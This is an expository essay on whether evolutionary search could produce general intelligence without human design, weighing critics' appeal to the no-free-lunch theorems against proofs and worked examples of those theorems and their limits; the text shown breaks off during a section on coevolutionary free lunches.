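# Can Evolution or Search Produce General Intelligence Without Human Design, and Do the No-Free-Lunch Theorems Forbid It?

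## The claim that AI can evolve by itself, and the objection to it

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science in which programs imitate natural selection. The computer keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Engineers mostly use these methods to tune designs and cut costs. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so some researchers hope that a search on a computer could produce general intelligence (the ability to learn and solve problems across the wide range of tasks that humans handle) with little or no human design. Critics reply that the no-free-lunch theorems, a set of mathematical results from the 1990s, rule this out.

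On 30 April 2020, *Science* ran an article by Edd Gent, headlined "Artificial intelligence is evolving all by itself", about AutoML-Zero, a Google project that evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematics. Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) quoted the *Science* article's description of programs that improve "generation after generation without human input" and included a reply from Jonathan Bartlett, a computer programmer and philosopher. Mind Matters belongs to the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which is committed to what it calls human exceptionalism. Bartlett said that "there is no universally good search through any search space", and compared the hope for one to the hope for a perpetual motion machine. He was not surprised that Google's search had solved some problems, but he thought it was a mistake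 to expect the same success on larger and broader ones. Eric Holloway, also quoted by Mind Matters, argued that people have to stay involved because machine learning advances through fundamental insights, and humans are the only known source of these.

Bartlett was partly answering a headline. The paper behind the news, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), claimed "minimal human design", so some human design remained. In a Google research blog post of the same name, Real and Liang (2020) called the work preliminary and said they had not yet evolved any fundamentally new algorithm.

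The ambition was seventy years old by then. Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He expected that nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would try one after another and see which learned better, a process he compared to mutation and selection. *A Quick Presentation of Evolutionary Computation* counts about ten independent beginnings from 1953 on, among them Alex Fraser's evolution of binary strings (1957) and Friedberg's idea of computers that program themselves through mutation (1958). Lawrence Fogel, an engineer in San Diego, aimed directly at artificial intelligence, starting in 1960 according to *Lawrence J. Fogel*, a biography on the engineering-history site ETHW. Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, mutated a finite-state machine (a simple device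 that turns a sequence of input symbols into output symbols), ran parent and offspring on the same past data, and kept whichever scored higher. John Holland's genetic algorithms, which Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, dates to 1975, also recombine pieces of two parents. John Koza's genetic programming, the subject of his 1992 book, evolves computer programs. By the late 1990s, practitioners were using these methods mainly for optimization, as Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997) observed in *Evolutionary Computation*. The older hope persisted, though. Lehman (2025), commenting on new work in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, thought that humans would probably not design the field's advanced algorithms in the future.

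### The objection in steps

Bartlett's remarks are brief, and a reader has to fill in some of the argument. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. No search method is good on every problem.
2. A process that evolved general intelligence would have to be good on every problem.
3. So no such process can succeed without human insight.

Premise 1, stated precisely, is a theorem, and the two sides agree on the mathematics. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. An algorithm that beats random guessing on one set of problems must therefore do worse than random guessing, on average, on the rest.

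They disagree over premise 2. "All possible problems" includes every possible way of scoring candidates, and nearly all of those ways are noise, with no pattern for any method to exploit. The tasks that humans handle are varied, but they are a tiny and unusual part of that collection. The premise is also ambiguous about which process has to be so versatile. A search for an intelligent system only has to find one, and could be hopeless at everything else, while the system it finds has to cope with many tasks. A no-free-lunch argument can target either the search or the system it finds, and each version needs its own defence.

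Taken at face value, premises 1 and 2 would imply that nothing can evolve general intelligence, with or without human help. The conclusion singles out humans because of Holloway's separate claim that they alone are known to supply insight. The theorem itself does not refer to people. Wolpert and Macready require that an algorithm "match" the problems it faces, and mathematically the match could come from a programmer, regularities in the physical world, earlier evolution or luck. So for any successful search, we need to find out what made it succeed and who or what supplied that.

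Their paper gives Bartlett some support on one point. They warn that the mere existence of structure in a problem is no reason to prefer one algorithm over another; whoever chooses the algorithm has to know the structure and build it into the algorithm. A defender of evolutionary search therefore can't just point out that the real world is orderly. But the warning is about what would justify choosing an algorithm in advance. An algorithm may fit its problem even if nobody could have predicted that it would.

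Critics also make an empirical argument, which is easy to confuse with the mathematical one. Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* relies on a 2018 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who reviewed the record of evolutionary computation and found no case of nontrivial software that had evolved from scratch without human assistance. One good counterexample would overturn that finding, but no experiment could overturn the theorem behind the mathematical argument, so that argument depends largely on whether the theorem applies.

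### How an evolutionary search works

The search space is the set of all candidates a search could examine, such as all programs up to a given length. A small example is the set of all strings of eight bits, of which there are 2⁸ = 256. The objective function, which people in evolutionary computation call fitness, is the rule that gives each candidate a score. If the score is the number of ones in the string, the best candidate is 11111111, with a score of 8. David Fogel's *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization* (1994) uses the same example with 100 bits.

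Wolpert and Macready use "problem" to mean an objective function, which assigns a score to every candidate. With nine possible scores and 256 strings, there are 9²⁵⁶ such functions, a number with 245 digits. The function that counts the ones in a string is one of them.

Black-box search, the third term, learns about the objective function only by scoring candidates one at a time. It can discover that 10110110 scores 5, but it has no access to the rule that the score is the number of ones. A person who knew that rule could write down the best candidate, eight ones, without searching. Wolpert and Macready therefore measure a search by how many different candidates it has to score, and they ignore computing time.

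An evolutionary algorithm is a black-box search with a population. The example below follows the cycle Real and colleagues used, with made-up numbers and a population of five, listed from oldest to newest.

| String | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 01100010 | 3 |
| B | 11010010 | 4 |
| C | 00001000 | 1 |
| D | 10110110 | 5 |
| E | 01001100 | 3 |

The algorithm first selects a parent by drawing three strings at random, say A, C and D, and picking the one with the highest score, which is D. It then copies D and mutates the copy by flipping one bit at random. If it flips the second bit, 10110110 becomes 11110110, which scores 6. The new string replaces A, the oldest in the population, and the average score rises from 3.2 to 3.8. The next cycle starts from this updated population.

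The mutation was only slightly lucky. D contains three zeros, so a random flip improves it three times in eight and harms it five times in eight. A harmed copy also joins the population, but it tends to lose when the algorithm next draws three strings and compares them. D served as a stepping stone, an intermediate candidate that scores well enough to survive and can lead the search to a better one.

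The same approach looks much more impressive with 100 bits. David Fogel started from 100 random strings and let each reproduce with a probability proportional to its score. He added crossover, which joins the front of one parent to the back of another, and the population quickly converged on the string of all ones. Random guessing would find that string about once in 10³⁰ tries.

The evolutionary algorithm works because flipping one bit changes the score by exactly one, so a good string's neighbours are also fairly good, and some are better. If the 256 scores are shuffled at random among the 256 strings, a string that scores 5 may have neighbours that score 2, 4 or 7, and its own score doesn't help predict theirs. Averaged over all such shuffles, the algorithm has to score as many different strings to find the best one as random guessing does. It succeeded on the original problem because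 the way it varies strings suited the way the scores were laid out.

### Where human design enters

In the toy case a person arranged that fit. Human design can enter a search through four design inputs: how candidates are represented, how they are varied, how they are scored, and what the search starts from. Bäck and colleagues similarly list representation, variation and the selection mechanism among the choices that distinguish one evolutionary algorithm from another. They also report that in many practical applications, people found the best solutions only after substantially changing the standard algorithms.

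A programmer's choices of representation and variation can together make the same problem easy or difficult for a search. Suppose the task is to find the number 16, candidates are whole numbers from 0 to 31, and closer numbers score higher. If the numbers are written in ordinary five-bit binary and mutation flips one bit, a search that has reached 15 (01111) can move only to 14, 13, 11, 7 or 31, all of which are further from 16. The target, 10000, differs from 15 in all five bits. If mutation instead adds or subtracts one, the search can get from 15 to 16 in a single step, even though the goal and the scores are unchanged.

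The way strings are scored can cause similar accidents. When the chance of reproducing is proportional to the score, as in David Fogel's example, a string with a score of 5 leaves five times as many copies, on average, as a string with a score of 1. Adding 1,000 to every score keeps the ranking the same but shrinks the ratio to 1,005 to 1,001. Selection then has almost no effect, and the population drifts at random.

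The starting point is the input people most easily overlook. *Science*, as quoted by Mind Matters, reported that AutoML-Zero begins with 100 algorithms that combine mathematical operations at random. According to Real and colleagues, the programs in their basic setup begin empty, with no instructions. In other experiments, they started from an existing algorithm and let evolution improve it. A search that starts from an existing algorithm inherits the knowledge people used to design it, so a report of its results means little unless it also gives the starting point.

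With the design inputs in view, "evolving by itself" comes apart into three claims that people often run together:

- No human designs the solution.
- No human designs the search.
- No human chooses the goal.

Only the claim about the solution holds for the toy example, and only in a weak sense, because whoever wrote the scoring rule already knew the answer. The claim becomes interesting when people can score an answer they could not have written, for instance by counting how many photographs a program labels correctly. Even then, someone may have chosen the photographs, the programming language and the kinds of mutation. All three claims hold for natural selection, at least on the standard biological account.

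The phrase "without human input" suggests all three. Real and colleagues claimed the first and a partial version of the second, but they picked the tasks themselves. The no-free-lunch objection applies mainly to the second, because it concerns how well a search suits its problem. Holloway's remark about insight also casts doubt on the first, because if fundamental insights come only from people, a search left alone will only refine what it was given.

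Turing wanted only a loose version of this, in which a human experimenter's judgment replaces natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than biological evolution because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness would probably think of a mutation to fix it.

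## The no-free-lunch theorem for search and its proof

Suppose two black-box searches each get m evaluations, where an evaluation means scoring one candidate. Run both on every possible objective function and tally the sequences of scores that each one meets. Wolpert and Macready proved that the two tallies are always identical. In symbols, for any algorithms A and B, any number of evaluations m and any sequence of scores s,

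Σ P(s | f, m, A) = Σ P(s | f, m, B)

Both sums run over all objective functions f, and P(s | f, m, A) is the probability that A's first m evaluations of f produce the sequence of scores s. If A makes no random choices, that probability is 0 or 1, and the sum is the number of functions on which A produces s.

This result implies the familiar claim that all algorithms perform equally well on average, but it is stronger. For example, if A finds a score of at least 90 within a thousand evaluations on 3% of all functions, B also does so on 3% of them, though not necessarily the same ones.

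### The conditions

The theorem requires the search space and the set of possible scores to be finite. Any search on a digital computer meets this condition, because the machine stores each number in a fixed number of bits. But *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorem holds for functions of real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) also cites continuous optimization as a setting where some algorithms do better on average, but adds that this insight alone has limited practical value.

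Wolpert and Macready count only the distinct candidates an algorithm evaluates. Real evolutionary algorithms do revisit candidates, for example when one mutation flips a bit and a later one flips it back. Wolpert and Macready exclude these repeats because their number depends on both the algorithm and the problem in ways too complicated to filter out afterwards. As a result, an algorithm that uses half its running time on repeats can tie with one that never repeats.

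Performance must depend only on the sequence of scores. It can be measured by the best score so far or the number of evaluations before the first acceptable candidate, but not by running time. The algorithm must also be a black-box search. This excludes methods such as branch and bound, which evaluate partial solutions to rule out whole groups of candidates at once.

Finally, every objective function has equal weight. Most of the argument about what the theorem means for evolution and AI concerns this condition.

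Within these limits, an algorithm can be arbitrarily sophisticated. It can use every score so far to pick the next candidate, and it can use random numbers, as evolutionary algorithms do. An algorithm that uses random numbers becomes deterministic once those numbers are fixed in advance, so it is a random mixture of deterministic algorithms. If every deterministic algorithm has the same tally, any such mixture has it too.

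### Three candidates and eight functions

The smallest interesting case has three candidates, a, b and c, arranged in a row. Each scores 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible objective functions. The goal is to find a candidate that scores 1.

One search always checks a, then b, then c. The other is adaptive. It also starts with a, but then moves to the neighbour, b, if a scores 1, or jumps to c, at the far end, if a scores 0. This is a crude version of the sensible policy of staying near good candidates and moving away from bad ones. Each function in the table is labelled with its scores for a, b and c, so 001 is the function on which only c scores 1.

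| Function (a, b, c) | Scores met, fixed order | Scores met, adaptive order | Fixed order finds a 1 within two evaluations | Adaptive order finds a 1 within two evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 | no | no |
| 001 | 001 | 010 | no | yes |
| 010 | 010 | 001 | yes | no |
| 011 | 011 | 011 | yes | yes |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | yes | yes |
| 101 | 101 | 101 | yes | yes |
| 110 | 110 | 110 | yes | yes |
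| 111 | 111 | 111 | yes | yes |

Each search finds a 1 within two evaluations on six of the eight functions. Unlike the other search, the adaptive search succeeds on 001, because it jumps to the far end, and fails on 010, because it jumps over the 1. A search that evaluated a twice would succeed on only four of the eight, so the equal result depends on the rule about repeats.

The two columns of scores contain the same eight sequences, each exactly once. The adaptive search changes only which function produces which sequence.

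### The proof

That observation holds for every algorithm and every finite search space, and it is most of the proof. Suppose an algorithm that makes no random choices runs until it has scored every candidate, and we record the scores in the order they are computed. Suppose also that two objective functions, f and g, produce the same full sequence of scores.

1. At the start the algorithm has no scores to go on, so it begins with the same candidate on f as on g.
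2. The two sequences match, so f and g give that candidate the same score.
3. The algorithm now has exactly the same record in both runs, so it picks the same next candidate, and f and g must agree on that one as well.
4. The same step carries through the whole search space. So f and g agree on every candidate, which makes them the same function.

Different functions therefore always produce different full sequences. With N candidates and K possible scores, there are Kᴺ functions and also Kᴺ sequences of length N, so each sequence is produced by exactly one function. In *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function*, English describes a search as a procedure that reads a function's scores and writes them out in another order.

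The same count applies to searches that stop long before scoring every candidate, as most do. After m evaluations, N − m scores remain, so a given opening of m scores can continue in K to the power N − m ways. Exactly that many functions produce that opening, whichever algorithm is running. With three candidates and scores of 0 or 1, the opening 00 can continue in two ways, so every algorithm fails to find a 1 within two evaluations on exactly two functions.

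Wolpert and Macready's own proof works through the search one evaluation at a time. Among all the functions that fit the scores so far, each possible score is equally common at any candidate the algorithm has not yet tried. Past scores therefore give no information about the next one, and no policy for using them can help. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* reports a gap in the written proof but accepts the theorem as correct, and the counting argument proves it in a different way.

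The same idea works with probabilities. TU Berlin's lecture slides *No Free Lunch* treat the scores as independent draws from a single distribution, so the next score has that distribution whichever untried candidate the algorithm picks. English (1996), in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, compared the candidates to identical roulette wheels, which pay out the same on average in whatever order a gambler visits them. The wheels can be biased as long as they all have the same bias, so algorithms can tie on average without equal weights on all functions. They also tie on some smaller sets of problems, which Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, identify as those closed under permutation.

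Wolpert and Macready proved a companion theorem for objective functions that change during the search. For any starting function, the theorem averages over every possible rule for changing it. The rule must be one-to-one, meaning that two different functions never change into the same function. Otherwise, the changes could gradually reduce all functions to a set that suits some algorithms better than others.

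### What determines how well a search does

The equal weights enter the theorem as one particular choice of P(f), the probability that f is the objective function a search actually faces. Other choices give other results, and a single formula covers them all:

P(φ | m, A) = Σ P(f) · D(f, m, A)

Here φ is some level of performance, such as finding a 1 within two evaluations, and D(f, m, A) is the probability that algorithm A achieves it on f in m evaluations. The sum again runs over all functions. It is an inner product, which means that two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and the results are added up. The list of D values describes only the algorithm, and the list of P(f) values describes only the world.

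In the three-candidate case, each search has a D list of six 1s and two 0s, so both succeed with probability 6/8 if all eight functions are equally likely. If neighbours tend to score alike, so that 010 and 101 never occur and the other six functions are equally likely, the adaptive search succeeds with probability 5/6 and the fixed order with probability 4/6. If 010 and 101 are the only functions that ever occur, and are equally likely, the fixed order always succeeds and the adaptive search succeeds half the time. These differences come entirely from P(f), since the algorithms are the same in all three cases.

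Wolpert and Macready treat each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per function. An algorithm does better the more closely its arrow lines up with the arrow for P(f). The uniform distribution's arrow lies along the diagonal, and every algorithm's arrow lines up with it equally well. For any other P(f), some algorithms line up better than others.

Wolpert (2020) estimates in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that researchers have spent thousands of person-years, perhaps tens of thousands, on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. He presumes that this work has produced algorithms aligned with the routes researchers care about. Nobody produced these algorithms by writing down P(f) and solving for the best one. Wolpert and Macready concede that it is often difficult to determine even a plausible P(f), and often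 difficult to derive a good algorithm from a known P(f). In practice, according to Wolpert, people often rely on informal arguments.

In *No Free Lunch*, an introduction to a reprint of Wolpert's work, Strauss and Balasubramanian suspect that many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how they violated the theorem's bounds. The formula also answers this challenge. An author with a successful algorithm has not violated the bounds, because the problems did not come from the uniform distribution. But the author still has to explain why the algorithm suited those problems.

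English argues that a search has no information about its problem, only a bias towards trying some candidates before others. A person may study a problem and then build a search with a suitable bias, but the knowledge belongs to the person. In 1996 English had attributed a search's performance to the prior information it had, but he took this back when he later republished the paper with corrections. The change matters for the dispute over design because information suggests that someone supplied it, whereas a bias can suit a problem for any number of reasons, including what Wolpert and Macready call "a fortuitous matching".

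### What the uniform distribution is for

The most common reply to the theorem is that real problems are not a uniform random sample of all possible functions. Wolpert does not dispute this. In his 2020 chapter, he writes that the theorems are in no way a recommendation to assume a uniform distribution. He treats it as a mathematical tool for comparing the functions on which one algorithm outperforms another with those on which it does worse.

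A hill-climber scores the neighbours of its current candidate and moves to the best of them. A search that moves to the worst neighbour does equally well at finding high scores, averaged across all functions. Each move only determines which candidates the search scores next, and when every function counts equally, their scores are unrelated to those of their neighbours. The second search also gets credit for the good candidates it scored but did not move to, since they are part of its record.

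Wolpert's summary is that an algorithm loses on as many functions as it wins, with each win or loss weighted by its size. The three-candidate example shows why the weighting is needed. Suppose we count the evaluations needed to find the first 1, and compare the order a, b, c with the order b, c, a. The order b, c, a is faster on three functions (001, 010 and 011), by one evaluation each time. The order a, b, c is faster on only two, by one evaluation on 101 and by two on 100. Each order therefore saves three evaluations in total, even though b, c, a is faster on more functions.

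In this example, the order a, b, c beats its rival by two evaluations on one function and never loses by two on any. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head minimax distinction. It gives someone who fears large losses a reason to prefer a, b, c even though the averages are equal. In 1997 they did not know how common or how large such asymmetries were.

Wolpert repeats the 1997 warning that knowing a problem has structure doesn't by itself justify choosing a particular algorithm, and the three-candidate case shows why. Someone who knows that the eight functions are not equally likely, but not which are more likely, still has no basis for choosing between the fixed order and the adaptive one. The two searches differ only on 001 and 010, so the adaptive search is better if 001 is more likely than 010, and the fixed order is better if 010 is more likely.

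He makes the point general by averaging again, this time over every possible distribution P(f) instead of every function. The tie comes back. The proof is short:

1. By the inner-product formula, an algorithm's expected performance under any particular P(f) is a weighted sum of its performance on each function.
2. Averaged over all distributions, each function ends up with the same weight, because nothing in the collection of all distributions favours one function over another. With eight functions, that weight is 1/8.
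3. The grand average is therefore the plain average over all functions, which the original theorem has already shown to be equal for every algorithm.

So if an algorithm does better than its rival on some distributions, it does correspondingly worse on the rest. Giving all distributions equal weight is also a choice, and someone who rejected equal weights on functions could reject it too. They would then need a reason to think some distributions more likely than others. Wolpert concludes that a formal case for any algorithm needs an assumption about P(f).

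Running two algorithms for a while and keeping whichever is ahead does not avoid this. Wolpert and Macready analyzed that policy for an arbitrary objective function. They fixed the scores that two algorithms had produced so far and averaged over all pairs of algorithms that could have produced them. On average, keeping the leader did no better from then on than keeping the other algorithm. An assumption about the objective function alone cannot justify the policy, because its success also depends on how the algorithms relate to that function and to each other. In practice, people normally compare algorithms that they already have some reason to take seriously, and these are a very different collection from all possible algorithms.

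A search with no guarantee of success can still succeed, so Bartlett's comparison with perpetual motion machines is mistaken. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break laws that hold in the actual world. The no-free-lunch average covers every possible assignment of scores, but a search only has to handle the problems it encounters.

### Equal does not mean bad

Under the theorem, all algorithms have the same average performance, but that performance need not be bad. It depends on how success is measured, and by some measures it is very good.

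Suppose any candidate in the top 1% will do. A random draw misses the top 1% with probability 0.99, so n independent draws all miss with probability 0.99ⁿ. To bring that down to 1%, n must be at least log(0.01)/log(0.99), or about 458.2. So 459 random draws find a top-1% candidate with 99% probability. (English's 1996 table has 458, because he rounded down.) The calculation does not depend on the size of the search space. In the same table, fewer than a million draws find a candidate in the top 0.001% with 99.99% probability. If candidates are ranked by score, with ties broken arbitrarily, these figures hold for random sampling on any finite function.

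On a typical function, other searches do about as well as random sampling. English showed in his later paper that almost all functions are highly random. For example, a function that assigns a 32-bit score to every 32-bit number has a complete table of scores that takes up 2³⁷ bits. Fewer than one in 2 to the power 134,217,728 of these tables can be compressed by more than about 0.1%. With so little pattern, good scores are scattered evenly through the search space. A search has no clues to where they are, but almost any order of visiting candidates soon reaches one. English concludes that optimization is easy in the typical function.

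This helps little when the goal is to evolve something specific. The top 1% is a relative standard, and in a large search space it can include poor solutions. If strings of 100 bits are scored by their number of ones, the top 1% begins at about 62 ones, so 459 random draws will almost certainly produce a string with at least 62. The target, which has 100 ones, is only one of more than 10²⁸ strings in that top 1%.

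The number of draws needed therefore depends on the fraction of candidates that would be acceptable. If that fraction, p, is small, random sampling needs about 4.6/p draws for a 99% chance of success. If one candidate in a hundred is acceptable, this approximation gives 460 draws, close to the exact figure of 459 found earlier. If only one in a trillion is acceptable, it gives 4.6 trillion.

The extreme case is a needle in a haystack, a function that gives one candidate a good score and all the others the same bad score. Tom English calls these the hardest functions to optimize. Every failure gets the same score, so it rules out only one candidate. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, any search has to score about half the space on average. For 100-bit strings, that is around 6 × 10²⁹ evaluations, or about 20 trillion years at a billion evaluations per second. Finding a bad score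 on the same function is trivial, since almost every candidate has one.

Nobody knows what fraction of all programs would count as generally intelligent. It is presumably minute, and if so, a search that does no better than random would in practice fail to find one. The mathematics supports Bartlett only up to this point. To succeed, a search must be well matched to an objective function that rewards partial progress. David Fogel's 100-bit problem gave a higher score for each additional 1 in the string. If it had scored the perfect string 1 and every other string 0, his genetic algorithm would have had nothing to guide it towards the perfect string.

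People can test whether a particular search has such a match. Wolpert and Macready suggest random search as a benchmark. If a fraction q of all candidates score below some level, m random draws all stay below it with probability about qᵐ. A search that suits its problem should reach that level sooner than this predicts. They add that this probability is also the share of all possible algorithms that would have stayed below the level on that function. An evolutionary algorithm that had reached only 62 ones after 459 evaluations would have done worse than most possible algorithms.

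## Which sets of problems the theorem covers

No search faces all possible problems, so the no-free-lunch theorem counts against evolution or AI only if it holds for some smaller set, such as the problems that occur in nature or in engineering. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley identified the sets for which it holds in 2001. As Igel and Toussaint restate their result, all algorithms have the same average performance over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

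A set of problems is closed under permutation if shuffling any member's scores among the candidates always gives a member of the set. With the same three candidates a, b and c, each scoring 0 or 1, the set {001, 010, 100} is closed because a shuffle can only change which candidate scores 1. Removing 100 leaves {001, 010}, which isn't closed because one shuffle turns 001 into 100.

### Why shuffling decides it

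The earlier proof showed that an algorithm always produces different full sequences of scores on different functions. On {001, 010, 100}, any algorithm therefore produces three different sequences, each with a single 1. Only three such sequences exist, so every algorithm produces each of them once, and all algorithms tie. The same is true of any group made up of all the arrangements of one collection of scores. Every closed set is one such group or several combined.

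A set that is not closed contains some function f but lacks g, a shuffled version of f. For any fixed order A of checking the candidates, there is an order B that undoes the shuffle, so that B produces the same sequence of scores on g as A does on f. Order A produces that sequence within the set, on f, but order B could produce it only on g, which is missing. The two orders therefore have different tallies, so they differ on at least one measure of performance.

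*Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) points out that, on a closed set, it doesn't help a searcher to know how many of the untested candidates have each score. Every arrangement of those scores is still equally likely, so the searcher has no reason to try one candidate before another. Igel and Toussaint show that if n of the N candidates are good enough, any search that never repeats a candidate needs (N + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations on average to find one. With 256 strings, that is 128.5 evaluations for a single target and about 16 for fifteen targets.

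Real problems are rarely equally likely, and Igel and Toussaint also proved a version for unequal probabilities. All algorithms do equally well if and only if shuffling a function's scores never changes its probability. Functions with different collections of scores can have very different probabilities. For example, all algorithms do equally well if 000 has probability 1/2 and 001, 010 and 100 have probability 1/6 each. In notes on his 1996 paper, English says that his theorem reappeared in this later work, and that the better-known no-free-lunch theorems are reinventions of basic results in probability.

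### How rare closed sets are

With three candidates and two scores, the eight functions fall into four groups by how many 1s they contain. A closed set is any non-empty combination of these groups, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed. With eight candidates there are nine groups, and 511 of about 10⁷⁷ sets are closed. For N candidates and K possible scores, Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, count (N + K − 1)!/(N!(K − 1)!) groups. Closed sets become a vanishing fraction of all sets as N and K grow.

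Closure is rare by these counts, but it may not be rare among the problems people actually face. The counts treat every set of functions as equally likely, and nobody's problems come from a random draw among sets. People object to the same kind of assumption about functions in the original theorem. Igel and Toussaint saw this difficulty and asked what would follow if the closed sets happened to be the important ones.

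In most practical problems, some candidates are neighbours, such as two strings that differ in one bit, and the difference between neighbours' scores is limited. For example, the function that counts the ones in an eight-bit string has scores from 0 to 8, but each flip changes the score by only one. Shuffling the scores can put 0 and 8 on neighbouring strings, which creates a jump of eight. A set that contains the counting function but allows no jump that large is therefore not closed. Igel and Toussaint proved this in general for any set in which every jump between neighbours is smaller than the widest range of scores. They proved a similar result for limits on the number of local minima, which are candidates that score lower than all their neighbours. If the score depends only on whether the number of ones is even, for instance, every flip changes it and half of all strings are local minima,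 which few people expect in a practical problem.

So the theorem almost certainly does not hold exactly for the problems people care about, but the departure from it may be tiny. Igel and Toussaint say that breaking the closure condition ensures only the possibility of a "Free Appetizer". For example, removing one non-constant function from the set of all 2²⁵⁶ functions that give eight-bit strings a score of 0 or 1 leaves a set that is not closed under permutation, but it changes any algorithm's average success rate by at most about one part in 10⁷⁷.

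### Sorted scores

The advantage can also be large. Suppose the scores never fall from a to b or from b to c. That leaves four functions: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A search finds a 1 on its first check in three of the four if it starts with c, in two if it starts with b, and in one if it starts with a.

If the scores never rise from a to c, the functions are 000, 100, 110 and 111. The ranking reverses, and checking c first becomes the worst choice. This illustrates Wolpert's warning that structure in a problem helps only an algorithm that suits it. Here it helps a searcher who knows the direction or happens to start at the right end.

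If someone knows that the scores are sorted but not in which direction, the possible functions are the same six on which the adaptive search did better earlier. Any first choice finds a 1 on three of the six, so the advantage appears only at the second step. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) point out in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that algorithms can tie by a particular measure even on a set that is not closed.

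Structure can also help more realistic searches. According to *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search*, a search that looks near good candidates can beat blind search when neighbouring candidates have similar scores.

### Almost no free lunch

Real objective functions also tend to be simple, in that a fairly short program can compute them. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2001), in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics*, argue that no exact no-free-lunch theorem can hold under realistic limits on complexity. But they also prove an "almost no free lunch" theorem. For every function that a search method optimizes efficiently, one can construct many related functions on which the same method does badly.

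Jansen's lecture slides *Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics* (2012) give the numbers for strings of n bits when the search is allowed 2 to the power n/3 evaluations. The example here uses 90 bits, which allows 2³⁰ evaluations, or about a billion. The function f is one on which the search does well, with N possible scores from 0 to N − 1.

1. Divide the 2⁹⁰ strings into 2⁶⁰ blocks of 2³⁰ strings each.
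2. Run the search on f. It visits at most 2³⁰ of the 2⁶⁰ blocks, so there is at least one block that it enters with probability no greater than one in 2³⁰.
3. Give one string in that block the score N, which makes it the best string anywhere, and keep the scores outside the block as they were.
4. Until the search enters the block, it meets the same scores as on f and makes the same choices. It will almost certainly use up its evaluations first.

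The other 2³⁰ − 1 strings in the block can have any of the N old scores, so there are at least N to the power 2³⁰ − 1 such functions. Most of them are complicated. But if the other strings keep their scores from f, the new function differs from f at only one string. Describing it takes only about 90 bits more than describing f, enough to name that string. A search that does well on f can therefore fail on a function that is nearly as simple.

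This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that simplicity alone guarantees success, but less so for someone who wants good solutions rather than the best. On the altered function, the search almost certainly still finds whatever it would have found on f, including f's best string. It misses one better string, which the rest of the function gives no clue to finding. The construction also works against any black-box search, whether or not a person designed it. Droste and colleagues conclude that search methods succeed only on functions "giving the right hints".

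### When simple functions are likelier

Everitt and colleagues asked what happens if simple functions are more probable than complicated ones, but complicated ones are still possible. They measured the simplicity of a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of the shortest program that outputs the function's table of scores, and gave each function a probability proportional to 2 to the power −K(f). A function whose shortest program is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. Running random coin flips as a program on a universal computer produces roughly the same distribution. They think this distribution is a natural choice for someone who believes that some unknown program generated the objective function.

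Under this distribution, algorithms no longer tie once the search space is large enough. The proof compares two needle-in-a-haystack functions that differ only in where the needle is. If the needle is the first candidate, a short program of fixed length can describe the function. If it is at a typical place among N candidates, the program needs about log₂ N bits to specify its position. The two functions are shuffles of each other but have different probabilities, so the condition for a tie fails.

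The gain, however, is only a constant factor. Everitt and colleagues proved that any search must on average score at least some fixed fraction of the space before it finds the maximum, so doubling the space doubles this minimum. This is because of needles, which are simple because describing one takes little more than giving its position. Together they keep a fixed share of the probability however large the space becomes, and they form a closed group on which no search can do better than any other.

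A separate proof covers searches that a computer can carry out. A short program can simulate such a search on every possible function and output one on which the search does worst. The program's length does not grow with the search space, so the worst function for any given search is simple and has a fixed minimum probability.

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the fixed fraction, which Everitt and colleagues expect to be very small. For a search that takes 100 bits to describe, the fraction in their proof is of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In a space of 100-bit strings, that is about one evaluation, which excludes nothing. They say that large differences between algorithms remain possible.

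The average can also mislead. Suppose that one problem in a million is a randomly placed needle among the 100-bit strings, and some search solves every other problem in a single evaluation. It still averages about 6 × 10²³ evaluations per problem. Most people would accept failure on one problem in a million and call this search extremely good.

Simplicity is therefore a poor guide to how hard a function is to search, though Everitt and colleagues note that it does much better in learning. They say that the field needs another criterion for search. Wolpert, discussing related work on learning, objects that such results do not refute the no-free-lunch theorems, because they start by assuming a particular prior. He is right, but critics of evolutionary search must themselves assume that shuffling the scores would leave the probabilities unchanged before they can conclude that a search will do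 no better than chance on real problems.

### Self-play and coevolution

Wolpert and Macready (2005), in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, found that some self-play algorithms beat others even on average over all possible problems. In self-play, players practise against each other to produce a champion, which then meets an opponent the searcher does not control. The champion is scored by its payoff against the most damaging reply the opponent could make.

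In their smallest example, the champion has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every combination pays either 1/2 or 1, so there are 16 possible payoff functions. Suppose training tries one reply to each move, and move 1 pays 1/2 while move 2 pays 1. The worst case for move 1 is then certain to be 1/2. The worst case for move 2 depends on the untried reply, which is equally likely to pay 1/2 or 1, so it averages 3/4.

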